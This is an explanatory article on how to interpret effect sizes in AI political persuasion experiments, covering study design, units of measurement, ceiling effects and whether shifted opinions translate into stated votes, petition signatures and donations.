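# Interpreting small per-conversation effects in AI persuasion experiments

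## How AI persuasion experiments are run and what they find

An AI persuasion experiment measures how much a conversation with a chatbot changes a person's opinion. Researchers instruct the chatbot, a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, to argue for a position, such as that the government should adopt a certain policy or that one candidate would make a better president than another. Participants rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and each unit on this scale is called a scale point. Researchers usually find that the conversation moved people by between a few and about fourteen scale points on average.

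Experts disagree about how much such numbers matter. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans, and found a difference of 2.9 scale points. An early draft described AI's potential to "pose a grave threat to democracy". In the *Peer Review File* (2025), which *Nature* later published, one referee warns that it "could be an overreach" to turn a shift of 2 to 3 points into claims about election outcomes, and another points out that a committed voter who goes from 100 to 98 has not conceded much. Lin and colleagues toned down the framing. Two other referees, Vargiu and Nai (2025), later called the effects "striking" in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nobody in this exchange disputed the figure itself.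 To judge how much it matters, a reader first needs to know how researchers arrive at such a number.

### From a first rating to an average effect

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a typical design. A British adult signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She passes a short writing test, answers some questions about herself and is randomly given one political issue. She answers three questions, on 0–100 scales, about how much she agrees with a stance on that issue, and explains her view in a text box. Software then randomly assigns her either to a chatbot that tries to persuade her or to a control group that gets no persuasion. If she gets the chatbot, she has to stay for at least two exchanges and can continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted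 seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants weren't paid more for staying longer. Afterwards she answers the same three questions.

Suppose her rating was 40 before the chat and 55 after it. We can't tell how much of the 15-point rise the chatbot caused, because no one knows what she would have answered without it. She might have changed her mind while writing out her reasons. She might have guessed what answer the researchers wanted and given it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Or her 40 might have been slightly low for her because she was feeling gloomy, and the 55 a return to her usual view. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones, whatever happens in between.

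A Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Some supporters of Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, put their chance of voting at 100 out of 100. After they talked with a chatbot that argued for Carney, this group's average fell by 1.2 points. The chatbot probably didn't discourage them from voting, since people who start at 100 can only stay there or go down. Lin and colleagues attributed a similar drop in their Polish data to regression to the mean.

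Researchers deal with this problem by means of a control group: participants whom they assign to no persuasion, often to a chat on a neutral topic. Because chance alone decides who goes where, the two groups are alike on average at the start, and whatever makes ratings drift acts on both. The average effect is then a simple subtraction:

average effect = mean second rating of people assigned to persuasion − mean second rating of the control group

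The subtraction removes drift but not all demand effects. After nine minutes with a chatbot that argues for higher taxes, a participant can guess which answer would please the researchers, but people who chatted about a neutral topic get no such hint.

The first rating does not appear in the formula, and random assignment makes the comparison fair without it, but using it makes the estimate more precise. People differ from one another far more than a conversation changes them, and by chance one group may contain a few more Trump supporters than the other. In the US election experiment, opinions about Harris and Trump were very far apart. The published regression implies a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) of roughly 43 points on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. With 2,306 people in two groups, the difference between the groups would have a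 margin of error of about 3.5 points in either direction without the first ratings, so a true difference of 2.9 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Researchers therefore fit an equation that predicts each person's second rating from the first rating and the assigned group:

second rating = constant + b × first rating + effect × group + unexplained remainder

Here "group" is 1 for persuasion and 0 for control. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the margin of error shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − r²). In the US experiment, the equation accounted for 94% of the variation in second ratings, almost all of it through the first rating. That leaves 6%, and √0.06 is about a quarter, so the margin of error falls from about 3.5 points to about 0.9. Lin and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.7. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method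 that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 studies.) A small effect can therefore be very well established, and the precision of the 2.9-point estimate has no bearing on whether 2.9 points is a lot.

Dropouts can bias the comparison. If stubborn people get annoyed by the chatbot and leave, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment in their 2025 experiments, with slightly different rates across conditions. They repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

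Studies of this kind are survey experiments, in which recruited and usually paid participants receive the message inside a questionnaire. In a field experiment, researchers instead randomize people they reach in ordinary life, at the front door or by mail, who can ignore the message. All the attitude results below come from survey experiments, so they estimate a conversation's effect on people who have agreed to take part in a study and then have the conversation.

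### Three research projects

The 2025 project by Hackenburg and colleagues is by far the largest of the three, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team tested 19 models, from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, on 707 political stances. They also varied the models' instructions, using eight persuasion strategies, and gave some models extra training in persuasion.

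Averaged over these conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 scale points toward the chatbot's side, compared with the control group. Among people who had initially disagreed with the stance, the average effect was 15.2 points. To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be with the best combination of model, instructions and training, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, basing each prediction on other people's data. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among initial opponents.

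In Lin and colleagues' US election experiment, each participant named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, then had three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and in Poland, with 2,118. With the standard instructions, the effects were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, more than three times as large as in the US.

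The experiments behind these three figures had no neutral control group. Half the participants talked to a chatbot on one side and half to a chatbot on the other, and 2.9, 10.0 and 9.9 are the differences between the two halves. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by only half that difference compared with a neutral chat, or about 1.5 points in the US and 5 in the other two countries. The Canadian 10.0 and the British 9.4 therefore don't show that the effects were about the same, because the British figure measures the effect of a single chatbot.

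The same team ran a smaller experiment, with 501 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and this one did include a control chat for people with strong views. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those in the control group. That comparison included only 99 people, and the confidence interval is wide, from 6.0 to 23.7.

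In the most recent of the three projects, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss one of ten UK policy stances by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Three of the four studies measured opinions, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models included several of the strongest available at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

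The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, also chose the ten stances themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 6.9 for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. AI moved people 13.9 points in the first two studies, and about a point less in an analysis that includes the third. Its lead over the debaters is 4.6 points in that wider analysis and 6.0 when the researchers compare the debaters only with the AI conversations from the same study. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had outperformed them, 43 of the debaters returned and moved people 9.7 points.

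The human results help in judging whether an effect is small. An effect of 5 points is about what an ordinary person achieved in a text conversation with a stranger, and a debating champion with a cash bonus at stake achieved only three or four points more.

### Why the results differ

The main attitude results are these, in scale points:

| Topic and participants | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
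| US presidential candidates, 2024 | Two opposed chatbots | 2.9 |
| Canadian party leaders, 2025 | Two opposed chatbots | 10.0 |
| Polish presidential candidates, 2025 | Two opposed chatbots | 9.9 |
| Psychedelics ballot measure, strong opponents only | Chatbot and control chat | 14.8 |
| 707 UK policy stances, average of all conditions | Chatbot and control group | 9.4 |
| The same, initial opponents only | Chatbot and control group | 15.2 |
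| Ten UK policy stances, leading AI models | Chatbot and control chat | 13.9 |
| Ten UK policy stances, elite debaters | Human and control chat | 8.3 |

The effect in the first row can fairly be called small, particularly once the 2.9 is split between two chatbots. But an average shift of 14 points from 15 minutes of text doesn't fit that description, and neither does the 26-point shift among initial opponents in the strongest conditions of the 2025 project.

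Part of the difference probably comes from how much people already know. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for most of a decade, and Lin and colleagues suggest in their reply to the referees that a few more facts could do little to change their views. Few people have thought as hard about most of the 707 policy stances in the British study. The data fit this explanation, since first ratings predicted second ratings much better in the US than in Canada or Poland. But the researchers could not assign people to countries at random. One referee in the *Peer Review File* raised polarization and the number of parties as other possible reasons, and the experiments don't rule them out.

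The average effect also depends on where people start. Someone who already rates a stance at 95 can rise only 5 points, so a sample made up mostly of supporters will show a small average effect however persuasive the chatbot is. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten stances in their 2025 project partly because public support for them was middling, which left room for movement in both directions. But room to move doesn't fully explain how far people move. In the Massachusetts experiment, strong supporters who faced a chatbot on the "no" side had most of the scale below them, yet they moved only 5.6 points relative to their control group. Strong opponents, who had as much room to rise, moved 14.8 points.

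The size of the effect also depends on how the chatbot is trained and instructed. In the 2025 British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. In the election studies, Lin and colleagues' instruction to avoid facts made a larger difference, reducing the gap from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points in the British data. Across these experiments, chatbots persuade largely by supplying a lot of information, whether or not it is accurate. In the 2026 project, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to replies of human length at human speed, which reduced its effect by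 4.2 points and left it level with the coached debaters.

This helps explain why the 2026 figure of 13.9 is much higher than the 9.4 of a year earlier. The 9.4 averages over weak and strong models and over good and bad instructions, while the 13.9 comes from leading models all given the instruction that had worked best before. The debaters' choice of topics may also have raised the 2026 figure, since a stance that is easy for a debater to argue is presumably easy for a chatbot.

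Researchers disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a written message does. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9.0 points, and a 200-word text by the same model moved them 6.1, about two thirds as much. At least for chatbots that argue about policy, the British result is more reliable because its samples were much larger.

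To judge whether an effect of "4 points" is large or small, a reader needs to know how the experiment was run. The comparison group may have had a neutral chat, or a second chatbot may have pushed them the other way. It also matters what the scale measured, how spread out people's answers were, how much participants already knew about the topic, and how many agreed with the chatbot beforehand. The effect may depend on which model was used and what instructions it had. The researchers may have taken the second rating a minute later or a month later, and they may not have checked whether anyone acted on the new opinion. Participants might never have had the conversation without being paid. Finally, an average of 4 points could mean that nearly everyone moved by about that much, or that most people stayed where they were while a few moved by 40.

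## What a shift of a few points means

Researchers report the results of persuasion experiments in four units that are easy to confuse. Suppose that people who talked with a chatbot rate a policy at 44 on average, while the control group rates it at 40. The answers in both groups have a standard deviation (SD) of 30. In the chatbot group 42% of people end up above 50, compared with 37% of the control group. A report could give this result as any of these numbers:

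| Unit | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale points | 44 − 40 | 4 |
| Standard deviations | 4 ÷ 30 | 0.13 |
| Percentage points, people above 50 | 42% − 37% | 5 |
| Relative change in the average rating | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |

All four are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't work out the others without knowing more about the answers.

### Converting between the units

A scale point is one unit on the scale a person uses to give a rating, and a percentage point is one hundredth of a group of people. The labels in papers don't reliably distinguish the two. Hackenburg and colleagues write "pp", the usual abbreviation for percentage points, when they mean movement on a 0–100 rating. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, write "0.203 scale points" for a 20.3 percentage point rise in the share of people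 who support a policy. It is safest to check which question participants answered and what the researchers did with the answers.

Relative changes depend on the starting level. "20% lower belief" in a claim could mean that the average fell from 80 to 64, which is 16 scale points, or from 20 to 16, which is only 4. The percentage also depends on which end of the scale one measures from. In the example above, agreement rises by 10%, but disagreement falls from 60 to 56, or by 7%. Some relative figures compare two effects. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their instruction to supply facts and evidence as 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. The two effects were 10.6 and 8.3 scale points.

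Expressing an effect in standard deviations (SDs), as a fraction of the spread in people's answers, allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. A shift of 4 scale points is 0.13 SDs if the answers have an SD of 30, and 0.27 if they have an SD of 15. The SD can vary this much within one study. On a 100-point scale, ratings spread evenly over the whole scale have an SD of about 29, and ratings spread evenly over only the lower half have an SD of about 14. A researcher who analyzes only initial opponents can therefore double the effect in SDs, even if the shift in points is the same.

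The size of a standardized effect also depends on which SD the researcher divides by. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, ratings had an SD of about 43 points, so the difference of 2.9 scale points between the two chatbots is 0.07 SDs. But first ratings predict about 94% of the variation, and what remains has an SD of about 43 × √0.06, or 10.5 points. Dividing 2.9 by that gives 0.28, which is four times as large. The 0.07 figure is better for judging how much opinion changed, because it compares the effect with how much people already disagreed.

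### Small, medium and large

Reports often label effects measured in SDs with words such as "small" or "large". The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 SDs a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. He offered these values to researchers who needed to estimate an effect's size to work out how many participants to recruit, and who had no better basis for the estimate. As an illustration, he noted that the average heights of 15- and 16-year-old girls differ by about 0.2 SDs, and those of 14- and 18-year-old girls by about 0.5. He also warned that what counts as small, medium or large depends on the field and the research method.

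Later writers repeated the warning, and some proposed other thresholds. In 2020, the education researcher Matthew Kraft argued that an effect of 0.2 SDs on school test scores should count as large, because most randomized trials of education programmes find smaller effects.

The same caution applies to persuasion. If ratings have an SD of 30, the 8.3-point shift that elite debaters achieved in the 2026 British project is 0.28 SDs, close to Cohen's "small". That label doesn't mean that champion debaters are bad at persuading people.

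When researchers plan a study, they still need to choose the smallest difference it should be able to detect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) explains how its researchers chose 0.15 SDs. In their pilot study, a chatbot had moved people by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, with an SD of 1.43. A difference of 0.15 SDs was therefore about a quarter of the chatbot's effect, even though it falls below Cohen's threshold for "small". The researchers write that they have "no scientific justification for this number". They chose it because a chatbot that lost a quarter of its effect would still be very persuasive.

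### Crossing the midpoint

Election results depend on how many people are on each side, so a reader may want to know how many people a shift moves from one side of an issue to the other. The average effect alone isn't enough to work this out. Suppose every opponent of a policy moves up by 4 scale points. If their initial ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 50, only those who started between 46 and 50 cross the midpoint, which is 4/50, or 8%, of the opponents.

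Now suppose instead that 80% of the opponents sit below 10, and the other 20% cover the range from 10 to 50 evenly. The people between 46 and 50 are 4/40 of that 20%, or 2% of all opponents. The average effect is 4 scale points in both cases, but the first case produces four times as many converts. As a formula:

share who cross = shift × share of people per scale point just below 50

In the first case, 2% of opponents are at each scale point below the midpoint, so a four-point shift converts 4 × 2% = 8% of them. In the second, 0.5% are at each point, so the same shift converts 4 × 0.5% = 2%. The formula assumes that everyone moves equally far. In practice people move by different amounts, so the true number of converts also depends on which people move most.

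If a population's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 4-point shift would raise the share above 50 by 4 percentage points. The two numbers were also fairly close in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, where participants gave a 0–100 rating and also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, ratings differed by 2.9 points between the two groups, and stated support differed by 3.1 percentage points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. In Canada, a 10.0-point difference in ratings corresponded to 8.4 percentage points for Carney and 9.8 for his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre. The match was looser in Poland, where a 9.9-point difference corresponded to 9.5 percentage points for one candidate and 6.3 for the other. Even a rough match isn't guaranteed. US ratings clustered near 0 and 100, so an even spread can't explain the match there.

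The midpoint of a scale can be ambiguous. Vargiu and Nai make this point in their signed review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript of the election study, which used a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. A person at 50 might like both candidates equally, dislike both equally or have no interest in either. Lin and colleagues replied that a direct contrast gave the cleanest measure, and that effects were of a similar size on the vote question, which also allowed a third candidate or not voting. That is a good answer for an election, because people can vote for only one candidate even if they like both. But the scale doesn't show whether a person who moved from 45 to 55 came to like Trump more or Harris less.

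### The same answers in two units

The experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can matter. The researchers recruited 12,988 people through Prolific in August 2025. Chatbots argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and to others that the US federal minimum wage should not be raised from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Control groups watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Afterwards everyone chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

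The researchers then recoded these answers to make the results easier to interpret, as they had planned before collecting the data. On tuition, they coded either kind of agreement as 1 and disagreement or indifference as 0. The average of these ones and zeros is the share of people who agree, so the effects are in percentage points. The effects were 20.3 points for tuition and 13.6 for the minimum wage. A short video of a human advocate had an effect of 13.5 points on tuition.

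Recoding discards a lot of movement. A participant who moves two steps, from "strongly disagree" to neutral, still counts as 0, while one who moves a single step, from neutral to "agree", counts as a convert.

The appendix also gives the effects on the original five-point scale, where they were 0.57 of a step for tuition and 0.52 for the minimum wage. If "strongly disagree" is 0 and "strongly agree" is 100, each of the four steps is worth 25 points, so the effects are about 14 and 13 points. The chatbots were therefore only about 10% more effective on tuition than on wages when measured on the full scale, compared with about 50% when measured in percentage points.

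Participants' starting positions probably explain this. Before the chat, they averaged 2.8 out of 5 on tuition, close to neutral, and 4.2 on raising the minimum wage. Many people in the wage conversations must have begun at "strongly agree". If they moved to "agree", the average changed without adding to the number of converts.

A second experiment, in November 2025, shows a larger discrepancy. Chen and colleagues assigned 6,157 people to a control video or to a chatbot that argued against whatever view they had stated at the start. Two of the results for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appear below the August results in this table:

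| Chatbot's position | Participants | Percentage points | Steps on the five-point scale | Steps × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition fees | All | 20.3 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | All | 13.6 | 0.52 | 13 |
| For a higher minimum wage (Claude) | Initial opponents | 20.1 | 0.41 | 10 |
| Against a higher minimum wage (Claude) | Initial supporters | 16.2 | 0.70 | 18 |

Claude moved supporters of a higher minimum wage by 0.70 of a step on the full scale and opponents by 0.41, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how many changed sides, 20.1 compared with 16.2 percentage points, could be due to chance, because there were too few opponents to estimate the effect on them precisely. Whether Claude argued better for the increase or against it therefore depends on whether we measure how far people moved or how many changed sides.

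The 20.3 for tuition is a share of people, while Lin and colleagues' 10.0 in Canada is a distance on a rating scale, so the two figures don't show that chatbots became twice as persuasive. Even the converted tuition figure of 14 is not quite comparable with the Canadian one, because it comes from a question with only five answer options. A participant who becomes slightly more favourable can move by 5 points on a 0–100 scale, but with five options she has to move by the equivalent of 25 or stay where she is. The Canadian figure also compares two opposed chatbots, not a chatbot with a control group.

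The recoding also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Chen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to supply facts and evidence, and report no overall advantage from it. In the recoded results, which are in percentage points, the instruction came out ahead in two of the four comparisons (two issues in each of two experiments). On the original five-point scale, it came out ahead in all four, as Hackenburg and colleagues would have predicted, although the gaps are tiny, at most 0.06 of a step, or about 1.5 points out of 100.

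Percentage points are still useful because a campaign cares about how many people support its side, and "20 more people in every hundred agreed" is easier to grasp than "0.57 of a step". Ideally, a paper reports both measures, as Chen and colleagues do in their appendix.

### People who have no room to move

Averages also shrink when many people start near the top of a scale and have little room to move up, which is called a ceiling effect. Lin and colleagues asked their US participants how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.1 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. At least half of the Harris supporters had answered 100 before the conversation. The difference was only 0.5 points among them and 5.2 among the rest. Trump supporters showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.8 points among those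 who started at 100 and 4.0 among the rest. The researchers made this split after seeing the data, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Vargiu and Nai suggested in their review that Lin and colleagues exclude people who already gave the chatbot's candidate the highest possible rating. Lin and colleagues agreed that ceiling effects probably made their estimates smaller, but preferred to report initial opponents separately, who all had plenty of room to move toward the candidate. This avoids the ceiling, but the result describes only people who disagree with the chatbot. A campaign that wanted to know the effect of talking to everyone would still need the smaller average across all participants.

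The average effect treats a move from 2 to 6 on the scale the same as a move from 48 to 52, but only the second is likely to matter for a vote held the next day. Lin and colleagues accepted this when a referee asked about people who "switched" across 50. They responded with the results of the vote question, which they summarized as effects of about 2 percentage points in the US and about 10 among initial non-supporters in Canada and Poland.

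The move from 2 to 6 may still have some value. A slightly less hostile opponent might be easier to persuade next time, or might campaign less for the other side. A person who has crossed from 48 to 52 could easily cross back. Counting converts gives the first person no weight and treats the second as a complete success, so it isn't obviously a better summary than the average.

### Statistical significance and size

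A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. Significance depends on both the size of the effect and the number of participants. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin of error, so a large enough study can detect an effect that makes no practical difference. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues found a small gain from tailoring arguments to the individual. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.22 to 0.64 scale points, excludes zero, but the gain is less than a twentieth of the effect of their average conversation.

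A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* mixed up statistical significance and effect size. The referee noted that the researchers had tested many outcomes and subgroups, and asked for a correction "to adjust the effect size". If researchers run 20 tests on pure noise, about one will look significant at the usual threshold, and such corrections make the threshold stricter to allow for this. Lin and colleagues replied that the corrections change a result's significance but not its estimated size. In the next round, the referee nevertheless wrote that the corrected effects "converge with earlier human-generated interventions".

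Lin and colleagues were right on this point, because a difference of 2.9 scale points remains 2.9 after any such correction. A better version of the referee's worry is that when researchers test many things and highlight only the significant ones, the highlighted effects will tend to be too large, because they passed the threshold partly by luck. This applies mainly to the study's exploratory results, such as differences between policy topics, because the researchers had committed to the main outcome in advance. When they added the corrections, only the comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics lost its significance, and they deleted the sentence that speculated about it.

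Even with the statistics settled, people described the size of the effects very differently. The referee who had warned against reading election outcomes into 2 or 3 points was considering how much the shift could accomplish in a national campaign, where many other messages compete for attention. Another referee considered how hard the shift was to produce, and found an effect on views of presidential candidates "especially noteworthy" because Trump is famous for inspiring strong opinions that are supposed to be almost impossible to change. Argyle (2025), commenting on this study and the British one in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, chose the phrase "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

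Lin and colleagues conceded to the referees that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional political advertisements, particularly in the US. They also maintained that such chatbots could meaningfully influence elections if deployed at large scale. As evidence, they cited participants' answers to the vote question, which came minutes after the conversation in the same survey.

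## Whether changed ratings lead to votes, signatures and donations

Psychologists distinguish between an attitude (how favourably a person views something, such as a candidate), an intention (what she expects to do, such as vote for that candidate) and an action (such as casting the vote). Someone can rate nuclear disarmament at 80, say that she would sign a petition for it, and then close the page when asked for her email address. Most AI persuasion experiments measure attitudes, some also measure intentions, and very few measure actions.

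### Predicting actions from ratings

Suppose that 30% of people who rate a petition at 60 sign it, compared with 35% of people who rate it at 70. The share who sign rises by 0.5 percentage points per scale point. If a conversation moves people by 8 scale points, a forecaster might expect 8 × 0.5 = 4 more signatures per hundred people:

effect on actions = effect on ratings × difference in the share who act per scale point

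Forecasting actions from changed ratings only works if the new rating reflects a real change of opinion that lasts until the person has a chance to act. People whom a chatbot has moved from 60 to 70 must also behave like people who were already at 70, some of whom may have cared about the topic for years. Finally, the conversation must not affect the action in any other way. If a chatbot gets someone to promise to sign a petition, they might sign it without changing their opinion of it, and the forecast would then be too low.

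### Stated votes

In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. The share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot. Each half of the experiment had about 1,150 people, so Harris gained about 25 voters and Trump about 16. These are net gains, so more people than this may have changed their answers, some in each direction. Some of the new Harris voters may have previously planned to stay at home rather than vote for Trump. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

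The size of the effect can depend on which options the question offers. In Poland, support for Karol Nawrocki differed between the two chatbot groups by 6.3 percentage points when participants chose among all first-round candidates, and by 13.3 points when they chose only between him and his main rival, Rafał Trzaskowski.

A candidate also needs supporters to vote. The Canadian chatbots clearly changed which candidate people preferred, but Lin and colleagues detected no effect on how likely the candidates' existing supporters were to vote. The estimates were 0.5 scale points for Carney's supporters and 1.6 for Poilievre's, with margins of error above 2. In Poland, the stated chance of voting rose by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters but did not detectably change among Nawrocki's.

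This experiment measured answers to a question about an imaginary election, although Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* begins with the claim that chatbots can "sway voters' choices". Voting for Harris takes more effort than clicking to say that one would, because a person has to go to the polls or send in a ballot, and may first spend weeks hearing from both campaigns.

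Lin and colleagues also could not measure how the conversations affected real votes. In their reply to a referee in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they explain that they debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it. Even a complete record of participants' votes would therefore not show what effect the conversation would have had without the debriefing.

How people say they would vote is still better evidence about elections than a rating is. The survey question offers much the same options as the ballot, and a person already in the voting booth needs no extra effort to act on a new preference. It is less certain that people will vote at all, or that they will still hold the preference when they do. Argyle and colleagues found that nearly all the kinds of AI message they tested changed both people's views on a policy and their stated support for candidates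 who shared those views. This suggests that attitudes and intentions often change together, but both were measured by survey, so the finding doesn't show whether people voted differently.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured actions directly, using real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Chatbots based on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign, in conversations that lasted seven minutes on average. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

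Participants who said afterwards that they wanted to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The experiments also measured several ways of giving money to the organization:

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
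|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's organization over another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from their own study bonus | +8 pence | Not measured |
| Clicked a button to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The clicking result is the weakest. It depended partly on one petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it. The effect on signing was fairly consistent across petitions.

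In March 2026, the conversations produced about one extra petition signature for every five people, although they raised support for the petition by only 0.15 SDs. That increase in support is below Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect and would be 4.5 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 30. Judged by the ratings alone, the conversations would have seemed to do very little.

One likely reason is that the chatbots had instructions to get people to sign, not just to agree. People in the control group could also sign, but nobody had spent seven minutes encouraging them to. The 19.7 points therefore include the effects of both the arguments and being asked to sign.

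### Whether the same chatbots are best at both

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most won the most signatures. The first experiment used 15 versions of the chatbot, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

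These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so they are compatible with the fact that people who like a petition are more likely to sign it. They are also very imprecise because the first is based on 15 data points and the second on eight, even though thousands of people took part. The standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.78 for the second. The experiments make a near-perfect correlation unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderately strong one.

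The correlation could also be low because the strategies differed little in their effect on signing. All eight increased it, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. A statistical test of the differences between the strategies gave a value of 22.4, when chance alone would produce about 7 on average, which implies that roughly a third of the variation came from chance. If most strategies are about equally good at getting signatures, no measure of attitudes can predict well which is best.

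The results for individual instructions are more informative than the correlation. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SDs, compared with 0.07 for the other instructions. But its effect on signing was almost the same as theirs, 12 percentage points compared with 13. In the second experiment, this instruction was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it ranked last of the eight at getting signatures, while a chatbot that could combine all the strategies ranked first. The researchers planned this analysis in advance for the second experiment but not for the first.

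The same pattern appears in how much people said they had learned from the conversation. Versions that scored higher on this measure had much larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But the correlations with signing were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

Attitudes and actions may also have changed in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Someone who already agrees with a petition has little need for more facts but may never have got round to signing it. The pattern held when the researchers checked whether supporters had no room to move up the rating scale.

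Forecasts based on ratings can therefore misjudge both the total effect and which chatbot is most effective. In these experiments, their estimates of the total effect would have been far too low. Much of the research on attitudes compares models, instructions and human persuaders, and its most consistent finding is that supplying a lot of information works best. A campaign that relied on this finding to collect signatures would have chosen the least effective of the eight strategies, although even that one worked well.

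The same may not apply to votes. Most people would not sign a petition on a given day without a prompt, so encouragement matters a lot. Many voters will vote anyway, and a change of preference could be enough to change their vote. Ratings may therefore predict regular voters' choices better than they predict signatures, but no experiment described here has tested this with real votes.

### Giving away a pound

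The fourth study in the 2026 project with debaters and canvassers measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a chatbot on a neutral topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because this approach had worked well in the petition experiments.

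People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.6 to 26.0. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.6. The AI was about three times as effective, although this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect is uncertain. The share of people who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 and detected no remaining effect of either kind of conversation.

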